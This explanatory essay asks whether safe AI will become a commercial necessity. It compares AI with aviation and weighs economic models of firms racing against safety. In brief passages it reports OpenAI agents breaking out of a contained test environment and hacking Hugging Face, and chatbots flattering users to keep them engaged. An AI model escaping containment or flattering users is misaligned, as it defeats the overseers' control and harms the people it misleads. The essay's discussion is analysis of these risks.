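# Will safe AI become a commercial necessity? The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

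## The claim that safe AI will be a condition of doing business

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend time and money on safeguards such as training, filters, monitoring and access limits, which stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Some people in the field see this spending as a handicap, because a careful company releases later and loses customers to its rivals. Some developers and researchers hold the opposite view, that safety will become a commercial necessity and firms will be unable to sell, insure or lawfully operate their products without it. The usual comparison is with aviation and nuclear power, because nobody today can sell an airliner or run a reactor without meeting demanding safety standards.

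The comparison leaves open, though, whether customers or a safety regime would push AI companies to make their systems safe. An airline that crashes a plane may lose passengers, but it also answers to a regime of licensing authorities, inspectors, accident investigators, courts and insurers. The difference matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because their mistakes could affect people who never bought anything from them.

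### Where the claim comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an early version of the argument in June 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Most of the article is about the technical problem of how to build machines that learn what people value by observing their choices. Near the end, Russell adds a commercial reason for optimism. He writes that "the domestic robot industry will be out of business" if a single badly designed household robot cooks the family cat for dinner because it wasn't designed to recognize that a cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

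In his story, the whole industry closes, not just the firm that built the robot. This is shared reputation, where one firm's accident damages every firm in its industry. It gives every maker a reason to worry about the least careful one. But a firm that skimps on safety bears only part of the loss, while a careful firm can go under because of an accident it had no part in. The story also suits his argument because the harm falls on the customer, is obvious the same evening, and was clearly caused by one particular machine. Plenty of AI harms have none of these features.

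Russell does not expect commercial incentives to be enough at the frontier. In a February 2026 interview in The Straits Times, *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because their investors would fire them. He wants governments to act. The two positions are compatible because homeowners can punish the maker of a bad robot even if investors can also punish a company for falling behind.

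The best-known commercial version of this claim comes from Anthropic, a frontier developer founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, which sells the Claude models. In a conversation at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), a student asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, how a safety company copes with the need for revenue. She answered that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, she said, and no business wants Claude to hallucinate more (state falsehoods as fact) or produce harmful answers. She argued that safety helps sell Claude because businesses are risk averse.

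She then qualified this, saying that safety and business were fully aligned "until pretty recently" and that the tension now is about time. Her example was Mythos, a new class of model that Anthropic held back from general release because of its potential for cyberwarfare, even though customers wanted it. Buyers pressed for the product before its maker thought it safe to sell, so this example from the claim's most prominent advocate is hard to square with the idea that buyers will enforce safety. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has also conceded that Anthropic finds it hard to balance safety against commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

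Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition in which one firm's safety practices push rivals to match them. Dario Amodei had already argued for it in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In January 2026, his sister described how it works in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. She said that large companies chose Claude partly because of its guardrails, and that competitors concluded they had to offer guardrails too. Hiring worked in a similar way, she said. Researchers interviewing at rival firms asked whether those firms had a team for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the rivals set up such teams. Her account is plausible, but she has an interest in it and named neither the customers nor the competitors.

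### The premises

Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. Buyers want safety.
2. They can recognise it, that is, tell a safer product from a less safe one.
3. An accident costs the firm responsible for it.
4. Safety costs a firm less than it earns.
5. Rivals must therefore follow.

The last step turns safety from a selling point into a necessity. Without it, safe AI could remain a premium product for cautious buyers while everyone else buys something cheaper or faster.

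This claim has respectable support in economics. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, summarises the research on product safety. If companies and consumers both know how safe a product is, and consumers care about safety, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. Accidents also damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits and perhaps burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore invest in safety out of self-interest.

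But this result holds only under certain conditions, and those are hard to meet for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. They could wait to see which products fail, but as Askell and colleagues point out, that leaves everyone exposed in the meantime. It is also a poor method when a failure might be irreversible.

Test scores do not fill the gap either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same as the more reliable versions on standard benchmarks, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the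 difference. Developers also lack full knowledge of their models' safety and cannot yet give the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

The claim rests on the premise that buyers want safety, but whether they do depends on the buyer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent blames competition in large part for chatbots that say whatever the user wants to hear to keep the user engaged. A flattering chatbot can harm its user and still be the one the user prefers. In an interview with Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Dario Amodei says that companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive, whereas selling to businesses brings a developer's incentives closer to safety. Amodei is arguing for Anthropic's business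 model, but his point also implies that the premise holds only in some markets.

### Safety for the customer and safety for everyone else

The word "safety" covers at least three things here, and a customer has a very different stake in each.

Reliability, which means doing what somebody asked without costly errors, is a kind of safety that customers experience directly. Kahn recounts a small test in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a testing company, let a Claude model run the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. The model told staff to send payments to an account that did not exist and gave every Anthropic employee a 25% discount. The shop's owner notices and bears losses like these, and so has good reason to pay for a better model.

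Customers may not demand protection from misuse that harms other people. Suppose a customer uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without that person's consent. The product did what the customer wanted, and the victim is not a party to the sale. Bengio and colleagues use this case to illustrate a market failure. The harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is therefore missing from its price. A developer that prevents the abuse pays for the prevention and may lose the sale.

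Protection from large-scale harm raises the same difficulty. Askell and colleagues give the hypothetical example of building an AI system with a faulty objective into critical infrastructure, such as a national power grid. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin recounts a small but real loss of control in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Real catastrophes add another problem, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a disaster would do a hundred times that much damage, the company's expected loss reflects only about one hundredth of the harm, and a company that considers only its own finances will base its spending on prevention on that smaller loss.

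Protection from misuse and from large-scale harm both belong to third-party safety, the protection of people who are neither buyer nor seller. Third-party safety overlaps with reliability. Faulty brakes endanger both the driver and pedestrians, so a driver who pays for good brakes also protects pedestrians. Something similar happens in AI. According to Kahn, many business customers believe it is harder to push Claude into giving bioweapon instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. A leaked secret hurts the customer directly and hate speech embarrasses it, while a bioweapon would mostly hurt strangers, but related safeguards may work against all three. Anthropic's executives treat reliability and safety as practically inseparable. How far the two overlap is an empirical question, and evidence that companies pay for accurate answers does not yet show that they would pay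 to protect strangers.

### Why sceptics expect the opposite

People in the field use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safe. It includes spending on testing and research, lost performance, as when a self-driving car has to keep to a lower speed, and lost income from products that a company declines to build, such as certain facial recognition systems. Delay can be the largest part. If releasing before rivals brings a lasting gain in customers, data or technology, known as a first-mover advantage, then a firm that spends six more months on testing could lose its position for years.

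When several firms are in this situation, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do. As Askell and colleagues describe it, one company cuts its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens the others', so they cut their safety work too. The companies end up in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but all of them are building riskier systems, and all would have preferred that nobody had cut safety. Economists have since built formal models of the problem, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw this pattern in September 2026, when the heads of rival laboratories called for slower development but none wanted to slow down without assurance that the others would too.

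Bengio and colleagues are closer to the sceptics. They write that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a firm which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. But the sceptical case also rests on uncertain premises. The previous year's edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, so the worry rests on economic theory and on other industries. It also accepts that damage to trust and reputation could, over a longer period, outweigh the pressure to hurry. First-mover advantages do not always exist, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI markets work this way, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut back on safety.

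*Don’t rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competition gets some problems fixed quickly, particularly those that annoy customers, but objects that some developers lag behind. Anthropic often cites its published safety framework as an example that others followed, but Meta took another 17 months to publish one. A slow follower is tolerable when the problem is reliability, since its own customers suffer and can leave, but much worse when the risk is large-scale harm, because one careless developer may be enough to cause it.

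### Who makes safety necessary

Safeguards could become a condition of selling AI because customers demand them or because lawmakers, courts or insurers require them. A firm may not care which, but the source matters a great deal for predicting what will happen. Customer demand needs no legislation, but it covers only the risks that concern customers. Lawmakers, courts and insurers can impose requirements that also protect third parties, but they have to act first.

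Companies in other industries that reward speed, such as pharmaceuticals, do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that this is most plausibly because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised minimum safety standards to a level that regulators and consumers accept. This explanation does not establish how much each factor contributed, which we would want to know before applying the lesson to AI.

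Each institution addresses a different weakness. A rule that binds every developer addresses the fear of falling behind. The columnist in The Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* observes that safety is no longer a competitive disadvantage once rivals bear the same burden. Liability makes the company pay for the victim's loss, although Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing law can do this for AI, where responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users. Compulsory insurance, proposed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), would make insurers enforce minimum precautions against catastrophe.

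In a middle case, companies may behave well because they fear the legal consequences of a disaster. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects developers to want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because of the public and regulatory backlash. The expert suggests that developers could jointly own an insurer and police one another through it. Max Tegmark, who founded the AI risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, is less hopeful about companies left to themselves. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he blames the laboratories for the race because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law but did not.

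### What would count as evidence

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The terms buyers write into contracts and the extra they will pay are better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Whether buyers can recognise safety depends on how well independent tests predict failures in real use. Aviation has decades of share prices and passenger numbers from which to estimate the cost of accidents, while AI has a much shorter record of incidents. In both cases, the loss to the firm responsible has to be separated from the loss to its industry. Comparing the same model with and without safeguards measures part of the alignment tax but leaves out the cost of delay. The dates on which rivals adopt a practice show whether they followed the first firm to adopt it, and the history of aviation and nuclear power helps to show whether customers or governments made them do so.

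Sales figures are easy to misread as evidence that customers want safe AI. Anthropic's app topped Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, and Axios takes this as a sign that consumers may not reward a company for putting competition ahead of safety. But a few days of downloads during a political quarrel could as easily reflect sympathy or publicity. Anthropic's sales to businesses may not show a demand for safety either. Kahn thinks the company won those customers largely because Claude was better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding.

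## What economic models predict about competition and safety

Sales figures cannot yet show whether customers reward safety, but economic theory can help identify the conditions under which they would. An economist building a model specifies the players, their options and what each stands to gain or lose, then works out what happens when all of them pursue their own interest. Recent models of the AI market reach quite different conclusions about safety, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who pays for an accident and how much a firm gains by being first.

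### A race without customers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams race to build an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could finish without precautions. It then chooses how many precautions to take, and these slow it down. The team that is fastest after this slowdown wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took few precautions.

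How much safety the teams give up depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is worth no more to it than a disaster. If there are n equally strong teams, enmity is e, and the race ends without disaster with probability S, each team's expected payoff is

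S/n + (1 − e) × S × (n − 1)/n

A team's expected payoff combines the value of winning with the value of seeing another team win. With five teams and a 90% chance of a safe ending, a team expects 0.9 if enmity is 0 and only 0.18 if enmity is 1. When enmity is 0, its payoff equals the chance of a safe ending, so it has no reason to cut safety. When enmity is 1, the four fifths of safe endings in which a rival wins are worth nothing to it, so it and its rivals may each gain by giving up some safety for a better chance of winning.

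Commercial rivals probably fall between these extremes. They may well prefer a competitor's success to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if the disaster would damage the wider economy in which they sell.

The model's main limitation for our question is that it leaves out buyers. The teams have no customers who might prefer a safer product, and they never have small accidents that might warn customers. The model is therefore a poor test of whether buyers can make safety a commercial necessity.

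### When business customers pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from the customers. One provider sells access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to several firms that compete with each other. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions from the public. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider's does not, because it doesn't fully control how the agency trains and uses the model. The game then runs in four steps:

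1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each client firm.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients compete by deciding how much to sell.

Everybody maximises profit. Clients care about safety because accidents raise their costs, and Tsoy writes a client's cost per unit sold as

a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of data used for safety training, b is the cost of the accidents that more data could prevent, and β is how quickly those accidents decline as the data grow. The remaining cost, a, covers production and the accidents that would occur even with a perfectly trained model. If b is 16 and β is ½, preventable accidents cost 16 with one unit of data, 8 with four units and 4 with sixteen. Each halving takes four times as much data as the one before, so a client stops adding data when the next batch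 would cost more than the accidents it prevents.

Competition leads clients to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking business from its rivals. It counts all of this as a gain, but the business it takes is only a transfer within the industry. With five clients, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β at ½, Tsoy's formulas imply that each client aims for about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

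Tsoy compares competing firms with firms that coordinate, so the result does not show that adding competitors always makes products safer. In the same example, raising the number of clients from two to five lowers each one's target for safety data by about 22%, because each sells less and has less to gain from cutting its accident costs.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety than its clients do. It pays nothing when a chatbot errs, and it gains from safety only because clients will pay more for a better model, in a negotiation that gives it just part of the value it creates. Suppose that provider and client split this value equally, that clients pay a flat subscription and do some safety training of their own, and that the provider's data carries over moderately well to the clients' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale). The provider then collects only about a quarter of the safety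 data that would be best for the industry. The clients would all be better off paying it to do more, but each bargains alone, and safety work that one client pays for also helps its competitors.

Tsoy briefly extends the model to several providers and concludes that competition between them lowers the fees without changing the amount of safety. This conflicts with the view of race-to-the-top advocates, who expect rivalry between developers to raise standards, though the result depends on how Tsoy models the bargaining.

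Splitting existing liability differently between clients and the provider doesn't change safety either, since the provider charges more for access to cover its share. New liability does increase investment if training can prevent most of the accidents in question. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable and gives the provider less reason to invest. Minimum safety standards work too, although a very strict one could persuade clients to do without AI or drive the provider out of the market.

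All these results are about reliability. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as safety data increases. Harm to a stranger affects a client's decision only if it could lead to a fine or damage the client's reputation. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, which would need to be measured for real models. These assumptions are reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot, but much less so for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

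### How much a firm should have to pay

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, do consider catastrophes, and they focus on when a firm releases its technology. They begin with a single firm that can release a new AI system now or test it first and decide later. At the outset, the firm knows only the probability that the system is safe. A safe system earns the firm a profit and gives customers a benefit beyond the price they pay, called consumer surplus. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm is liable for only part of the damage.

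Such a firm makes two errors from society's point of view. It ignores the harm that others bear, which makes it too eager to release. It also ignores the benefit to its customers, which makes it too reluctant. The two errors cancel out when

(harm − liability) / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Suppose the harm is 1,000 and consumer surplus is twice the firm's profit. Liability then has to be 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333, and others bear the remaining 667 or so. The intuition is that a firm that receives a third of the benefit should bear a third of the harm.

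For example, if the firm's profit is set at 1, consumer surplus is 2 and the harm is 1,000. In a single period with no chance to test, society gains from a release if the probability that the system is unsafe is below about 0.30%. A firm with a liability of 333 would use the same cut-off. A firm that had to pay the full 1,000 would be too cautious, releasing only if the risk was below 0.10%, while a firm with a liability of only 50 would accept a risk of almost 2%.

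The last case may be the most realistic for a large disaster, because a company worth fifty times its profit can't pay more than that in damages. Customers could add to the pressure by leaving after an accident, since lost business affects the company's decision in the same way as damages do. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so even if every customer left, its total losses would still be smaller than the harm it caused.

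### When it pays to be first

When Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their model, even a well-chosen liability may not be enough, because each firm also worries that the other will be first.

How serious this worry is depends on the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues describe several possible sources of that advantage. Users generate data that helps a developer improve its product, which attracts more users. A developer with better models can use them to build the next generation faster. Customers who have fitted an AI system into their work, or adapted it to their habits, find it hard to switch. Frontier models have become so expensive to train that the market may have room for only a few developers. The strength of these effects is uncertain. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if extra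 data soon stops helping.

Each of the two firms can release its system immediately, or test it during the first period and release it in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. If they release at the same time, they share the market equally. If one releases alone and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

A numerical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a firm that serves the whole market earns 1 per period with a safe system and loses 10 with an unsafe one. An immediate release then loses money on average in the first period, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. Suppose also that testing would catch any flaw, and that an early firm with a safe system keeps 80% of the market. If the second period counts as much as the first and the two systems' risks have a correlation of 0.5,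 the formulas give a firm these expected profits:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Firm releases early | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.42 each, when they could have earned 0.47 each if both had tested. Their early releases also expose the public to flaws that testing would have caught. This is a race to the bottom, since both firms rush even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

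The result depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. In this example, both firms would test if an early firm kept only 55% of the market. If it kept between about 56% and 62%, each firm would do best by copying the other. Both might test, but either would rush if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Above about 62%, each firm would rush whatever the other did.

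A race is more likely when the two systems are similar. Many AI products derive from the same few underlying models, so they may share the same flaws or be safe for the same reasons. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms can expect to compete in the second period. A head start is worth most when both firms are competing.

Choi and colleagues also mention that the early firm's larger share could reflect a premium that customers pay for a technology with a proven record. This complicates the idea that cautious customers restrain developers, because in that case their caution rewards the firm that first tried its system on the public and gives both firms a reason to hurry.

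Firms can also release too slowly. If two systems have identical risks and private testing is poor, a firm can best learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each may then wait for the other to go first, even when their joint profit would be higher if both released at once. As the danger increases in the model, the race to the bottom generally gives way to this kind of hesitation, and eventually neither firm would release early under any arrangement. The hesitation hurts the firms' profits more than it hurts the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm is large, society usually does best if both firms hold back.

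Choi and colleagues assume that a release is reversible. An unsafe system does its damage in one period, and then the firm withdraws it. Learning from a rival's accident makes sense only under this assumption. It may be true of a faulty product, but a developer cannot recall a model once someone has copied it, and some catastrophes would leave nobody to learn from them.

In principle, policymakers could correct the firms' incentives by setting the right liability and then reducing both the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for making these structural changes, particularly if fear of missing out is driving the race. They conclude that direct, risk-based regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

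### When everyone suffers from the winner's mistake

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model pay for their own accidents. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a disaster that hits every firm no matter who caused it. Its firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

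Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both the industry's total speed and the probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (2026), the abstract of a talk on an earlier draft, suggests one reason. A firm's recklessness matters only if that firm wins. A firm with nine equally strong rivals will probably lose, and then its caution will have protected nobody.

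If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Suppose ten equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm 1,000, including any that had dropped out. A firm in the race expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −192. If it leaves and the other nine continue with the same risk of catastrophe, it expects −200. Staying is slightly less bad, so all ten stay, although each would be better off if the race had never started.

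This example is a serious problem for the idea that fear of disaster will make companies careful. The firms fully understand the danger and would suffer from it themselves, but leaving doesn't protect them.

Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the research.

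### Can one careful firm slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also have a result that favours safety-minded companies. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. This is probably because a rival who expects less pressure from that firm has less need to sacrifice safety to stay ahead. The result is the closest any of these models comes to a race to the top, and it doesn't require customers who care about safety.

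A company's promise to go slowly is hard to make credible, because the company has a reason to break it if it falls behind, and its rivals know this. A published policy that the company can rewrite at any time will not reassure them much. A commitment that it cannot easily undo, such as a binding contract or a legal obligation, should work better.

Even a credible commitment by one laboratory to slow down might not achieve much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the laboratories race, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from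 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers illustrate how the incentives work and are not a forecast. They are still useful for comparing remedies. In the model, if every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power and kept racing, the probability of catastrophe would still be about 54%. Most of the protection comes from having more time to learn about safety before the most dangerous systems arrive. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

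Gan also estimates how much of the problem comes from the contest for leadership and how much from each laboratory bearing only part of the danger it creates. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule when the starting risk is 75%, and about 44% when it is 25%. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

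Firms that meet repeatedly may have another way to restrain each other. In Gan's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and the danger depends partly on how far safety research has advanced. Both can stay slow if each expects that starting to race would immediately make the other race too. This restraint doesn't require laws or pressure from customers, but it is fragile. The firms could still end up racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI, and Gan notes that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide how advanced their systems are.

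### When theory supports the claim

Economic theory best supports the claim that safe AI will become a commercial necessity where the buyer of an AI system pays for its failures, notices them in time to choose a different supplier, and can get a more reliable product by paying for it. The developer must also receive enough of that payment to make the safety work worthwhile. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for everyday errors in business software. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches a similar conclusion, on the grounds that this kind of safety work is hard to separate from ordinary improvements in quality, so fierce competition should produce a good deal of it. But the paper argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

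The advantage of being first also has to be small enough that a careful firm can survive a delay. It would help if customers could switch suppliers easily and research spread quickly. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing research would also make the laboratories' systems more alike. In Choi and colleagues' model, similarity encourages racing by making a head start more valuable, so it would matter much less if nobody could keep a head start.

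The conditions are much harder to meet for third-party safety, because a developer can't pay damages beyond what it owns, and one company's caution helps only to the extent that its rivals believe in it and respond. For catastrophic risks, these models therefore mostly support the sceptics' view unless a rule binds all developers. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support industry-wide regulation because it relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, so an executive who asks for regulation while racing ahead isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

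## How aviation made safety a condition of flying

In the early 1920s, nobody in the United States needed a licence to fly or sell a plane. Aviation firms and many others who hoped to make money from flying wanted the federal government to change that. Their history helps to distinguish customers' fear of buying from government bans on sales by unsafe firms, which the comparison with AI tends to confuse.

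### An industry that asked for rules

Early flying was deadly for the people who did it for a living. *The New Frontier of Aviation* (National Archives, 2021) reports that the government's Air Mail Service had one death for every 273,000 miles flown in 1921. Of the first forty pilots the service hired, only eight were alive eight years later, according to *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011), a doctoral thesis on American aviation between the world wars. Other pilots bought surplus army training planes and toured the country selling rides. No authority checked their skills or their planes, and flaws in a new design often emerged only after the maker had sold it.

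Most Americans saw flying as dangerous entertainment, which was bad for business. Passengers could not tell a safe plane from an unsafe one, so a manufacturer could not win them over just by building safe planes. Aircraft makers hoped that official airworthiness certificates would remove unsafe designs from the market and give the public a reason to trust the rest. Airlines also wanted federal regulation because they feared a patchwork of state and local rules and wanted the government to lay out a national network of air routes. In 1921, more than fifty executives petitioned the president for federal leadership, and Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, called theirs "the only industry that favors having itself regulated" by Washington.

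Hoover was exaggerating a little. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, calls the remark not quite accurate and describes an aviation lobby that often failed to agree on what to do. Congress had little reason to listen anyway, because people who were afraid of flying avoided it rather than campaigning for safer planes. Several bills failed to become law.

Two events in 1925 changed this. Airlines could not make a profit from passengers alone, so Congress passed the Kelly Act, which let private companies carry the mail in return for most of the revenue. This meant entrusting government mail to companies that nobody supervised. Meanwhile, General Billy Mitchell and his allies were campaigning for a single department to run civil and military aviation. President Calvin Coolidge wanted something cheaper and less radical, so he appointed a board under the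 banker Dwight Morrow. The board heard 99 witnesses and recommended a civil aviation bureau inside the Commerce Department.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the law. Downs gives most of it to Coolidge, while Lee's *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* (1984) emphasises how Hoover encouraged the industry to work out solutions through its trade associations. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the lawyer who drafted much of the law, published by the modern regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), stresses pressure from commercial interests. These accounts are compatible. Firms wanted a law and helped to shape it, but for several years their support was not enough to get one passed.

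The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department the power to license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. Under the first regulations, aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, their pilots and the mechanics who repaired them all needed licences, and anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. Nervous passengers had given the industry a reason to seek rules, but the law made safety a commercial necessity because a firm could no longer lawfully operate without it.

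### A danger that no airline could remove alone

By the mid-1950s, American air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, while the budget of the agency that controlled it had been shrinking. Radar covered only the areas around large airports. Elsewhere, pilots often had to rely on seeing each other.

On 30 June 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes what happened next. The TWA crew asked to climb from 19,000 to 21,000 feet, but controllers refused because the United flight was using that altitude and the two routes crossed. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. This would put them under visual flight rules, which made pilots responsible for avoiding other aircraft, so the controllers mentioned the United flight and agreed. Flying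 above the clouds took the plane to 21,000 feet anyway. A controller in Salt Lake City later received position reports showing that both flights were at the same altitude and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. The rules did not require the controller to warn either crew, and neither was warned. At about 10:31 the planes collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people on board died.

Passengers could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful airline, because even a perfectly run TWA would have shared the sky with United. Each airline imposed this danger on the others as an externality, and removing it required a traffic control system that everyone, including the armed forces, had to obey. Investigators listed shortages of air traffic control staff and facilities among the factors that may have contributed to the collision.

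There had been plenty of warnings. The United States had eighty mid-air collisions between 1950 and 1955, though none involved two large airliners. Four months before the Grand Canyon collision, President Eisenhower appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the problem, and in May 1957 Curtis's report proposed an independent aviation agency. According to *Air Law*, a law review article on the legislation that followed, Congress saw the need for immediate action only after several major accidents, including two crashes between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958. Eisenhower signed the law that August, and the new Federal Aviation Agency, which later became the FAA, opened on 31 December, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

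Flights between countries also needed common rules. A commission that met from 1922 to 1946 drew up international rules on airworthiness certificates and crews, according to *International Standards and Recommended Practices* by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO, now a United Nations agency, grew out of the Chicago Convention, which 52 states signed in 1944. It counts more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, all agreed by consensus among its member states, which now number 193. It also audits whether states comply, according to *How ICAO works*, a guide from the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA. Common standards make it harder for a country to attract airlines with lax rules, which matters for any industry that can move between countries.

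### How the safety regime works

Regulators certify the aircraft, the airline and the pilot separately, because a well-designed aircraft can still crash because of poor maintenance or bad flying. A type certificate approves a design, and each plane built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Many of the tests have a clear pass mark. Since 1967, for example, makers of large airliners have had to show that everyone can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds. The airline's certificate covers matters such as training, maintenance and operating procedures. A 2015 rule also requires American airlines to have a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks. Pilots need a licence and regular medical examinations.

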